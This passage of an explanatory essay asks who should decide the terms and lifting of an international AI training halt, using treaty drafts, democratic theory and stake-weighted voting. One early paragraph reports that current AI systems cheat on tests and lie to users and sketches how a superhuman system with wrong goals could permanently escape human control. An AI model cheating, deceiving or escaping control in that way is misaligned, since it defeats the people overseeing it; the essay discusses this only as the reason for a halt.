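# Who should decide on an international AI halt: everyone at risk, or the states able to build and enforce

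## What a halt on AI development is and which decisions it requires

A halt on AI development is an international agreement that forbids AI training or research beyond set limits until stated conditions are met. No such agreement is in force. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have proposed several, which differ in how strict the limits would be and how long they would last. Under each proposal, someone must set the terms and later decide when the halt may end. Only a handful of states (the frontier states, today chiefly the United States and China) have a realistic prospect of training the most capable systems. Who should decide is disputed because the danger, if these researchers are right, extends to everyone else as well.

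### What a halt would restrict

Developers train a modern AI system by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its output improves. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). With the same methods, a larger run generally produces a more capable system. A large run also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so computation is an obvious thing to limit.

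*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover new runs on the scale of some models that anyone could download in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

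The draft also restricts chips so that the thresholds can be enforced. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

A halt may also restrict research, because a cap on computation does not stop progress by itself. As Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, better algorithms and data keep improving the systems that developers can train under a fixed cap. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would yield what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, so an unchanged limit would be 32 times looser in effect. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence (AI substantially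 smarter than humans at every cognitive task), along with research that would undermine verification.

### Why some people want one

The argument for such drastic measures is roughly as follows. Engineers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. It emerges from training, and nobody can yet read the system's weights well enough to explain why it made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. AI systems are getting better at pursuing long tasks on their own, and some cheat on tests and lie to users although their developers have tried to prevent it. If developers build a system that outperforms people at everything, and its goals are slightly wrong, people may lose control of it for good and have no chance to correct the mistake.

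The argument depends most on its last step, which has the least direct evidence behind it. Misbehaviour in present systems shows that training is imprecise, but not that a far more capable system would try to take control or would succeed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they offer general intuitions here rather than a full defence. They rely partly on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. These figures are judgements, and most respondents gave a lower chance. Still, a 10% chance of extinction is enormous by the standards governments apply to nuclear plants, and a person can think the risk warrants a treaty without thinking catastrophe likely.

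Governments have used similar language. The declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but also praised AI's "enormous global opportunities", so a government could sign it without wanting a halt.

There are also reasons for a halt besides the risk of losing control of AI, including engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, mass unemployment and a breakdown of nuclear deterrence. These reasons broaden the possible coalition, but a state that joined for fear of unemployment and one that joined for fear of extinction will later disagree about when the reason for the halt has gone away.

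### Four decisions

An international agreement to halt AI development involves at least four decisions, and an argument about who should make one of them may not apply to the others.

Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so whatever principle one favours for who should decide, a halt by treaty cannot begin in earnest unless the states building frontier AI systems agree to stop. Other states also give up the option of building such systems later, though that loss is harder to see.

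The parties then have to set the limits. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, as Scher and colleagues concede when defending their own cautious numbers. Choosing 10²⁴ FLOP over 10²⁵ therefore depends partly on how much risk the parties will accept for how much benefit, which technical expertise can inform but not settle.

Enforcing a halt means finding chips, inspecting data centres, and pressuring states that stay outside it. A state with no capable intelligence service and no leverage over the chip supply can vote for inspections but can do little to carry them out.

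The last decision is when to lift the halt, meaning to relax or end it. Under a cap on computation, this means setting the limit again, at a higher number and with more knowledge. Lifting the halt too early would expose people everywhere to the risks of AI, including people in states that never signed, while lifting it too late would withhold whatever medicine or growth the technology would have brought. The 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a public call to prohibit superintelligence, would require both broad scientific consensus and strong public support before the prohibition is lifted.

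### How a halt might end

Of the four decisions, lifting a halt has had the least attention, and Finke tried to fill this gap in a July 2026 workshop paper. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed an agreement capping training computation, but that some weaker potential developers have not. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so states comply mainly to avoid the damage to their reputation if they are caught breaking the agreement.

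Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions from termination conditions. Meeting a relaxation condition allows the parties to raise the limit, which moves the agreement to its next phase. A termination condition is a type of relaxation condition that ends the agreement for good, since removing a limit is the extreme case of raising it. The distinction matters because a halt could loosen in several steps, and the parties might reasonably demand wider consent for the last step than for the first.

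Finke surveyed the main existing agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific exit criteria that would void the whole treaty. They mostly contain rules for a state that wants to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw with three months' notice over "extraordinary events"; North Korea did so in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. The Paris Agreement allowed withdrawal after three years with a year's notice, and the United States has invoked that clause twice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was more fragile because, after a minimum term, any signatory could end it for all of them by giving notice without reasons, as Japan did.

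These older treaties are less helpful as precedents than their number suggests, because they lack a test for when a halt has achieved its purpose. Most people who propose an AI halt need such a test because they want the technology's benefits eventually.

Finke finds a weakness in each proposed way of deciding when a halt ends. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect no renewal would use the time to prepare to race. A council of experts could judge whether safety research has advanced enough, but signatories may weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. The halt could end after a period without AI accidents, but anyone who wanted it to continue could stage an accident, and a lack of accidents under a limit is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

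The recommendation is to halt development for five years and decide the conditions for relaxing the halt during that time. The parties would set up an organisation to draft these conditions, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The parties would then have to accept the draft. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the halt by two more years or let it end. Any party could also withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period Finke bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

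Two features of this design affect who really decides. First, extending the halt takes agreement, and on the natural reading the halt expires without it. A small state that refused to accept lax conditions might therefore help end the halt instead of keeping it in place. The influence a state gets from a veto (the power to block a decision alone) depends on what happens when the state uses it. Second, the withdrawal clause means that states with equal votes can have very unequal effects on the halt by leaving. If the United States or China left, the halt would probably be over in practice, however the other signatories had voted, whereas Portugal's departure would change very little.

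Finke then adds a variant, in a single sentence: if agreement among all signatories looks too unlikely, the treaty could designate a subset of them whose approval is enough to move to the next phase. This is a sensible remedy for deadlock, since more than thirty governments rarely agree on anything difficult. But Finke does not say which states would belong to the subset. It might be the United States and China alone, or it might also include the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that advanced chip production depends on. It might instead be a large majority of signatories, or a group chosen to represent different regions. In any of these cases, countries outside the agreement would have no vote. In Finke's scenario these may include India, Nigeria and Brazil, although Finke considers the risk to be one for all of humanity.

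### Two senses of legitimacy

People who object to a small deciding group usually say that it would lack legitimacy, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make binding decisions, and in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right. A council of two powers might be widely accepted, perhaps because the public is frightened, without having the right to decide for the rest of the world. The governments with the data centres might also ignore a world assembly that did have the right.

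Who should decide is a normative question that opinion polls cannot answer. But beliefs about who should decide still matter. If signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations, as Finke assumes, a halt that most governments regard as an imposition will be harder to sustain.

### The position in December 2026

Diplomacy has not come close to any of this. In July, Finke described efforts towards an agreement as "still in very early stages", and nothing Washington and Beijing have announced since then amounts to a limit on development.

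In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promised a further exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. About six weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

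The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no limit on training. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails", but he gave no content or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent reported a further understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

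The dialogue has produced intentions, but both governments are still competing. The United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. At least one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

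The United Nations could not impose a halt through its AI bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose reports must not prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. Neither can bind a state. This fits Natorski's finding that, up to mid-2025, states kept the decisions in their own hands and made mostly non-binding international commitments on AI. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

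So nobody has yet had to say who belongs in Finke's subset, and two principles would select very different members. The affected-interests principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its egalitarian version gives every person exposed to the risk an equal say over a halt. Capability-based weighting gives states votes, seats or vetoes according to their power to build frontier AI or enforce a halt.

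## The affected-interests principle and the people it includes

The affected-interests principle comes from Roman private law. A rule in Emperor Justinian's sixth-century Codex required that everyone approve what affected them all alike (*quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur*). It applied to joint guardians of a ward, none of whom could end the arrangement without the others' consent. Medieval lawyers extended the rule to public affairs, and Edward I of England quoted it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to Parliament.

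The Roman rule required approval, so a single guardian could block the rest, whereas the modern principle requires only participation. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its standard form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts that Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and then turned directly to its awkward consequences. People in one city might get a vote on schools but none on zoning. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

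A Brazilian or Nigerian watching Washington and Beijing negotiate a halt could say much the same. Fung and Gray illustrate the problem with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas builds a gun that fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get milder weather or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. The American authorities fail to regulate him, and foreign governments send spies to Texas, with one also sending soldiers. Fung and Gray add that if the United States were well governed and its people supported the project because they expected to gain, American democracy would have worked as intended, but the people harmed abroad would still have no say.

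A company training a dangerous AI system would resemble the billionaire in that a choice made in one jurisdiction changes everyone's prospects. But a system that escaped control would also harm the people of the country that built it, so a frontier state has a selfish reason for caution that the Americans in the altered story lack. The state would also collect a large share of the profits, so it may judge acceptable risk differently from a country that shares mainly in the danger.

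### Who counts as affected

Democracy means rule by the people, but a vote cannot settle who the people are, because someone must first decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that the all-affected principle attracts theorists because it seems to solve this problem by giving a vote to everyone the decision affects.

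The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, that the affected-interests principle cannot work in its obvious form, which gives a vote only to the people whom the decision actually affects. Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument with a choice between two options, one that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. A alone may vote if the first option wins, and B alone if the second does, so nobody can list the voters until the result is known. The list would also be wrong, because both A and B had an interest in which option won.

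Lifting a halt could harm everyone, while keeping it could deny a patient a cure that better AI might have found. A halt that prevents a disaster leaves the people it saves living much as before. If only a change in someone's situation counts as an effect, those people had no claim to a say in keeping the halt.

Goodin's remedy is to include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect, whichever option wins. The options can change too, because the same money or time could always have gone to something else that benefits other people. Goodin therefore extends the vote to proposals, and to proposals for proposals. The principle then gives "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Goodin accepts this as the ideal, concedes that it might be wildly impractical, and suggests looking for the feasible arrangement that comes closest.

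Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect a person's interests. Lagerspetz uses "probably" in his own version of the principle, where he says competent adults should have an equal right to participate if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. This would keep most electorates small, but whether an effect is likely depends on which options are considered, and someone has to choose them. Lagerspetz concludes that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, which he regards as a serious problem for the principle.

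His statement also leaves people out. Future generations cannot vote or authorise a representative. Their lives are much of what human extinction would destroy, so even a vote of everyone alive would omit a large part of what is at stake. Lagerspetz also thinks that only harms create a right to participate. The patient who misses a cure because of a prolonged halt is no worse off than she is today, but worse off than she would have been had the halt ended, so whether the halt harms her depends on the comparison. Goodin's argument compares the options with one another, so anyone who accepts it should count her.

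### Boundaries and bystanders

Theorists adopted the principle to draw boundaries between decision-making bodies. Lagerspetz objects that, on Goodin's reading, there are ideally no boundaries to draw. Real institutions must have boundaries because the ideal is out of reach, and something other than the principle has to determine where they go.

The ideal does not even help to rank the alternatives. Lagerspetz points out that if a decision affects all of humanity and humanity cannot vote on it, it does not follow that the next largest group should decide, because the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a vote in that group. Finke's proposed treaty between the NATO states and China illustrates the problem. If eight billion people cannot vote on lifting the halt, the choice might pass to all governments, to the signatories, or to the United States and China alone. A council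 of all the signatories would be larger than a council of two, but the extra members would all be allies of the United States, so it is not obvious that the larger council would represent humanity better.

Part of this objection does not apply to an AI halt. On most questions, Goodin can include everyone only by counting remote and merely possible effects. But if a training run puts every human life at risk, a much stricter version of the principle that counts only likely and serious harms already includes everyone. Lagerspetz himself says that even the most ardent cosmopolitans would entrust only a handful of genuinely global issues to a world government. A risk of extinction would surely be among them. The principle therefore identifies an electorate for this decision, although it does not settle who should act when that electorate cannot assemble.

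Lagerspetz also worries about voters with nothing at stake. He imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, in which a million others may also vote. Goodin thinks the million are harmless, because people without an interest in the matter would vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes cancel only approximately. If a million people each toss a coin, the margin between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so even a unanimous group of 1,000 would lose roughly one time in six. Lagerspetz thinks it is a more serious problem that real people vote on prejudices, mistaken interests and opinions about how others should live, rather than at random. If 51% of the million lean the same way, their margin is 20,000, and the 1,000 cannot outvote them.

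This worry has little force against a world vote on a risk of extinction, because everyone is at risk. It is stronger for the smaller decisions that a halt requires, such as how inspectors should behave inside a data centre or what to pay the owners of idle chips, which affect a few people greatly and the rest hardly at all. A supporter of the principle should therefore want a very wide electorate to set and lift the limit, and much narrower bodies to run the halt from day to day.

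### When people dispute the risk

All this assumes that the danger is real, which many opponents of a halt deny. Lagerspetz argues that schemes giving more votes to people with more at stake work only if everyone already agrees on the issues, the interests involved, the size of the effects and a fair way to balance them, which are the things people in politics disagree about.

The same difficulty arises in deciding who gets any vote at all, because governments would first have to agree on much of what the voters are supposed to decide. A government that is sure its companies' systems are safe will conclude that a new training run endangers nobody abroad, while one that expects a catastrophe will conclude that the same run endangers everyone.

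Disagreement about the probability of extinction matters less for who should have a say than for whether to lift the halt. In a world of eight billion people, a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at 1% must still accept an expected 80 million deaths, and a risk to each person that no safety regulator would call trivial. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 50% may disagree about lifting the halt, but they should agree about whom lifting it would affect. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths falls to 8,000, and the risk to each person is comparable to that of driving a few hundred kilometres. Only an estimate near that level would support the claim that the safety of people abroad is not significantly at stake. Even then, AI's other harms and benefits would cross borders and affect them. And if nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, as Scher and colleagues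 concede, nobody is in a good position to be confident that the risk is that low.

Someone still has to decide which fears count. If the state that wants to build decides, it can exclude its critics by declaring its project safe. American federal courts face a similar problem when they decide who may bring a case. At the outset they require only a plausible allegation of injury, and they leave the proof for later. A comparable rule for a halt would count people as affected if a substantial number of informed people took the risk to them seriously.

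A critic can fairly object that such a rule would also internationalise decisions about nuclear power or gene-edited crops, sometimes because of fears that turn out to be groundless. This drawback seems acceptable where the feared harm is both fatal and worldwide, which is a reason to confine the rule to a few extreme risks.

### Choices that belong to someone else

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a choice doesn't give anyone a right to vote on it. In one of his examples, four men want to marry the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. In another, an orchestra depends on its conductor, Arturo Toscanini, for its success. If he retired, the musicians would probably have to take worse jobs, but they have no right to vote on his retirement. The woman and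 the conductor have the right to make these choices, however much others may gain or lose.

Critics of the affected-interests principle extend this reasoning from individuals to countries. As Hayward (2024) summarises their argument in *Autonomy, Affectedness, and Associations*, the members of a political society should decide what they do within their own boundaries, just as a person decides alone whether and whom to marry, because otherwise they do not govern themselves. A frontier state could defend itself in the same way, since the chips belong to its companies, which operate on its territory and under its laws. Foreigners may gain or lose from what the companies build, but the state could argue that this no more entitles them to a say than it entitles suitors to a say in whom someone marries.

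The comparison fails because people have a claim not to be killed, whereas the rejected suitor had no claim to the marriage and the musicians had none to Toscanini's labour. Owning a gun doesn't give anyone the right to fire it over a crowd, even if the bullet will probably miss. Nozick could hardly disagree, since his theory rests on rights against the use of force. He even allowed people to prohibit acts that only risk violating those rights, provided that they compensate anyone the prohibition disadvantages. On this view a halt could be just, though those who impose it might owe money to the people who lose by it.

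The strength of this reply depends on the size of the risk. People impose a small risk of death on strangers whenever they drive, and states run nuclear reactors near their borders without giving neighbouring countries a vote. A frontier state could therefore argue that its AI projects, like those reactors, are not risky enough to require giving outsiders a vote. Whether that is true depends on the evidence about how dangerous the projects are.

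Even if a state may not impose a risk as it pleases, it does not follow that everyone else may vote on it. Carens (2024), in *Membership within and beyond Borders*, separates the question of who has the right to decide from the question of which decisions are morally acceptable. Writing about immigration, he argues that some options should be ruled out whoever is voting. Desperate migrants might agree to work without basic rights, but their agreement would not make the arrangement acceptable. Similarly, if a gamble with AI violates the rights of those it endangers, a majority vote of humanity cannot make it acceptable.

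Carens adds that the marriage example hides how little freedom the woman had. In the early 1970s the law did not let her marry another woman, and a woman who stayed single faced serious social and legal disadvantages. Other people had limited her options before she chose. The states in a halt could face a similar problem. If two powers write the ballot so that the only choices are a higher limit or no limit, giving everyone else a vote achieves little.

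Taken strictly, the argument from rights would require the consent of every person at risk. One refusal would then keep the halt in place forever, as with the Roman guardians, and hardly anyone would accept that rule for eight billion people. The case for a vote needs the further premise that some risks are too large for one state to impose at its own discretion, but not so large that every reasonable person would forbid them. People will disagree in good faith about whether to run these risks, and they need a common procedure for deciding. This premise is plausible and supports a global vote better than the mere fact that everyone is affected. But a defender of the frontier states could accept it and still propose a procedure other than a global vote.

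Nozick's examples suggest a difference between starting a halt and ending one. If the United States and China stop building more powerful systems, foreigners who miss the benefits are in much the same position as the suitors, at least if nobody owed them those benefits. If the two countries start again, they expose foreigners to a danger those people have a claim to be spared. The two countries might therefore be entitled to start a halt on their own but not to end it without others' agreement. This reasoning applies only to restraint they impose on their own companies, not to forcing other countries to stop.

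### The people whom a halt would bind

The main rival to the affected-interests principle is the all-subjected principle, under which people are owed a say if a decision binds or coerces them, not merely if it affects them. Lagerspetz links it to the history of suffrage. Olympe de Gouges argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

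The principle seems to avoid Goodin's difficulty about A and B. Lagerspetz discusses an argument by the political theorist Ludwig Beckman that everyone in a jurisdiction is equally subject to its authority, so we can say in advance who they are. Lagerspetz replies that this makes everyone "affected" only by definition. Many Finnish laws, he says, have no practical bearing on him, because as a middle-aged academic with little property he is in no position to obey or break them.

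Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, shows that this principle extends the vote beyond a country's own residents, because states also make laws for foreigners abroad. States claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere in the world, who counterfeits their currency, and many now do the same for terrorism. If being bound by a law earns a vote on it, these foreigners should have a vote on at least the laws that apply to them.

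Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state owes the foreigners it keeps out a democratic justification for its border controls, because it coerces them as well as its own citizens. David Miller replied that closing off one option while leaving a person many others is prevention, not coercion.

Their disagreement matters when the members of a halt enforce it against countries outside it. If the members threaten to punish a company in such a country, or to destroy its data centre, for training a system above the limit, the company and its staff are subject to the halt on almost any account. A university in the same country that cannot buy chips because the members have stopped exporting them is a harder case. Abizadeh's reasoning could be extended to include it, while Miller's distinction suggests that the members have only prevented a purchase. A farmer there who will never need such chips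 loses nothing he would have used, but his government can no longer choose its own AI policy, and as a citizen he shares in that loss.

Enforcement therefore gives outsiders a claim they might not otherwise have had. The members cannot consistently deny a country a vote because it never signed and then apply the limit to it anyway. Self-defence could justify stopping a dangerous training run without consultation, since nobody has to consult a person before stopping him from doing something deadly, but it does not justify writing permanent rules for another country without hearing from it.

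The all-subjected principle has a strange implication for lifting a halt. Lifting a halt repeals a rule, and a repeal binds nobody. If the halt had bound only Americans and Chinese, only they would have a say in ending it, even if ending it might kill everyone else. A defender could count exposure to an inescapable deadly risk as a kind of subjection, but then the two principles would give the same answer and there would be little reason to distinguish them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reach a similar position by a different argument. They reconstruct the most credible version of the all-subjected principle, find that it still has serious difficulties, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

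### A say and a vote

A person can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a council meeting or at the United Nations, joining a protest, and belonging to a union that bargains with an employer. They also describe a passive kind of influence, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Some of the critics Hayward describes think decision-makers should consider the interests of everyone a decision affects, but need not give outsiders a vote.

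Lagerspetz goes somewhat further, saying that people have a presumptive right to be heard when a decision significantly affects their lives. This might mean a right to be informed and consulted, to complain or appeal, to sue, or sometimes to demand that the decision-makers reconsider. He argues that equal votes make sense only among the citizens of a modern state, because the state acts in the name of all of them. The American government's decisions may affect him more than the Finnish government's do. That may give the American government a duty to consider his interests, but it does not entitle him to take part in American politics. Hospitals, universities and companies likewise consult people without giving them equal power.

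This is a sensible account of most effects that cross borders, but it is much less satisfactory for a risk of extinction. Appeals, lawsuits and second thoughts are useful while a mistake can still be corrected. If lifting a halt led to a permanent loss of control, no later hearing could put it right. People would have to be heard before the halt was lifted, when those in charge could listen and go ahead anyway. People in non-frontier states therefore have good reason to want some power to delay or stop the lifting. But this reason comes from the irreversibility of the harm, and it does not show that everyone's share of that power must be equal.

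In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, a comment for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the Stockholm political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal hold that governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a direct or indirect say on equal terms. They infer that those whom AI affects should decide together what its governance is meant to achieve. They also criticise the public debate over whether to put AI development on hold, because it concentrates on the merits of particular proposals and overlooks who sets the agenda. By this standard, if two countries had written the conditions for lifting a halt, it would not be enough to let every country vote on whether those conditions had been met.

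Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern in a broader survey of the field, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish access to political power, which may require participation and political equality, from its exercise, which may require effectiveness, transparency and accountability. Two powerful states could do well by the standards for exercising power, running a halt competently, publishing every inspection report and explaining all their decisions, while giving the rest of the world no access to that power.

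Technology companies cannot speak for the people left out either. Erman and Furendal accept that companies have useful expertise and may promote transparency, but nobody has authorised the companies to decide on anyone's behalf. Authority can be delegated, as when the Geneva Conventions gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. A council of scientists could in principle be given the authority to judge when a halt should end. But its mandate would have to come from bodies that already had the right to decide, so delegation does not settle who should decide.

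In later work, Erman and Furendal state the principle more cautiously. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they say that because AI affects everyone, its development should "arguably" be under democratic control, and that who should have a say depends on why one values democracy. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they warn that control by a few powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies, and call for structures that let those affected influence regulation. Influence is a weaker demand than a say on equal terms. According to the description of their Stockholm University research project, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence and its Democratic Challenges*, theorists have not yet worked out what a collective decision by those affected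 would involve. An indirect say, for example, could mean a vote cast by one's government, which is worth little to people who had no part in choosing that government.

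## Whether everyone affected should have an equal say

Under the affected-interests principle, being affected by a decision gives people a claim to take part in it, but some people's claims seem stronger than others'. If a new road would demolish one family's house and add a minute to another family's drive to work, both are affected, but few people would give them equal influence over the route. Lagerspetz observes that a financial loss that is serious in most contexts looks small beside the loss of someone's life. If people's right to vote comes from their interests, it seems natural to give more votes to those with more at stake.

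European governments once gave wealthier people more say in elections, partly on the grounds that public decisions had larger effects on people who owned more. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, a voter had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid. Prussia sorted voters into three classes by their taxes and let each class choose a third of the electors, so the two richer classes, between 13% and 20% of adult men, could dominate its politics. Lagerspetz calls these systems instruments of class domination, but he thinks the reasoning behind them was at least consistent, and he doubts that the all-affected principle alone can explain what was wrong with them.

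### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey defend unequal votes on egalitarian grounds. They argue that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are concerned with how well people's lives go rather than how much money they have, and they give no extra votes for strong feelings. They also reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people several votes, because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still influence the result by persuading voters.

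On this account, "one person, one vote" is a special case that applies when people have roughly equal stakes, as citizens do in a general election. A town decides local matters because outsiders have little at stake in them, and a person decides alone what to believe because nobody else has a stake in it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that many issues now have worldwide consequences, so the principle calls for some kind of world government.

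They argue that equal votes can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with a great deal to lose must then submit to people whom the decision barely affects. They also argue that votes in proportion to stakes give people more control over their own lives. Their last argument, about outcomes, rests on a short theorem.

Suppose the choice is between lifting a halt and keeping it. Let dᵢ stand for what person i would gain if the halt were lifted, with a negative number for a loss. Everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote has the weight |dᵢ|, the size of the gain or loss without its sign. The votes for lifting then add up to the total of all the gains, and the votes for keeping the halt add up to the total of all the losses. Lifting wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, which is to say when

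d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ > 0.

If votes are weighted by how much each person has at stake, the option with the greater total benefit wins, even if everyone votes purely out of self-interest. An equal vote counts how many people gain but not how much, so a majority with little at stake can impose a large loss on a minority.

With more than two options, each pair needs its own weights. A person might care a great deal whether the parties keep a limit on training or abolish it, but hardly at all whether they keep it or raise it slightly. Equal votes can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Weighted votes avoid this because they rank every option by a single total. The general version of the theorem also allows a gain to count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

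### Equal danger and unequal stakes

Suppose ending the halt would give Ruth, Omar and Lin each a 5% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 5. Ruth expects a benefit of 12 from more powerful AI, while Omar and Lin each expect 2.

| Person | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Stake | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12 | 5 | +7 | Lift |
| Omar | 2 | 5 | −3 | Keep |
| Lin | 2 | 5 | −3 | Keep |

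With equal votes, the halt continues by 2 to 1. If votes are proportional to stakes, Ruth's 7 votes outnumber Omar and Lin's combined 6, and the halt ends.

All three people face the same danger, yet Ruth has more votes than the other two combined because she would profit most from AI. People equally exposed to a risk can have unequal stakes in the decision, so the shared danger alone is not enough to justify equal votes. But if Ruth stands for the shareholders and citizens of a frontier state, weighting votes by stakes returns the decision to the people a wider vote was meant to restrain.

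The total for the three is +1, so Ruth could pay Omar and Lin slightly more than 3 each and still gain. All three would then want the halt to end. Such payments are possible whenever the total is positive and people can transfer the benefits to each other, but the weighted vote doesn't require Ruth to pay anything.

Angell and Huseby defend proportional votes as the best reading of the affected-interests principle, which they base on personal autonomy. They argue that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects her, regardless of her votes on other matters. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails 2 to 1 and nobody gets what matters most to them, whereas all three pass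 with proportional votes.

This illustration is attractive partly because everyone wins something large in return for losing two small things. A decision to lift a halt doesn't come with other decisions in which the losers win something large. If Ruth wins, Omar and Lin take on the danger and may never win anything comparable.

Angell and Huseby consider the worry that proportional votes would favour the rich. They reply that the amount of money at stake does not determine how strong an interest is. The interests of a few poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life might together outweigh those of a billionaire with a large investment. They also think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

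Their reply changes who Ruth is likely to be. Another fortune makes little difference to how well a rich investor's life goes. Someone with a fatal disease that better AI might cure has far more to gain, and she has less to lose in a catastrophe because she may not live long anyway. A healthy twenty-year-old has more to lose than either. So stake-weighting favours whoever expects the largest net benefit, and they need not be the people who make the most money from AI.

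Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also allow stakes to be measured in a way that gives priority to the worst off. If Omar and Lin are poorer than Ruth and their interests count for a fifth more, their stakes rise from 3 to 3.6 each and they win by 7.2 to 7. Angell and Huseby object that this builds a contested theory of justice into the vote before anybody has voted on it. They have a point, because the extra fifth decides the example and nobody can tell whether a fifth is right without a theory of justice. They also claim that someone barely affected by a decision could then have a larger stake than someone whose life plans depend on it, merely because the first person is slightly worse off than he ought to be. That seems to misread the theorem, in which the weight depends both on how much the decision changes a person's situation and on how badly off he is.

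### Measuring a stake in a gamble

The calculation for Ruth, Omar and Lin subtracts the expected loss from the expected benefit. If Lin expected a benefit of 5 instead of 2, her stake would be zero and, oddly, she would have no vote on a decision that might kill her.

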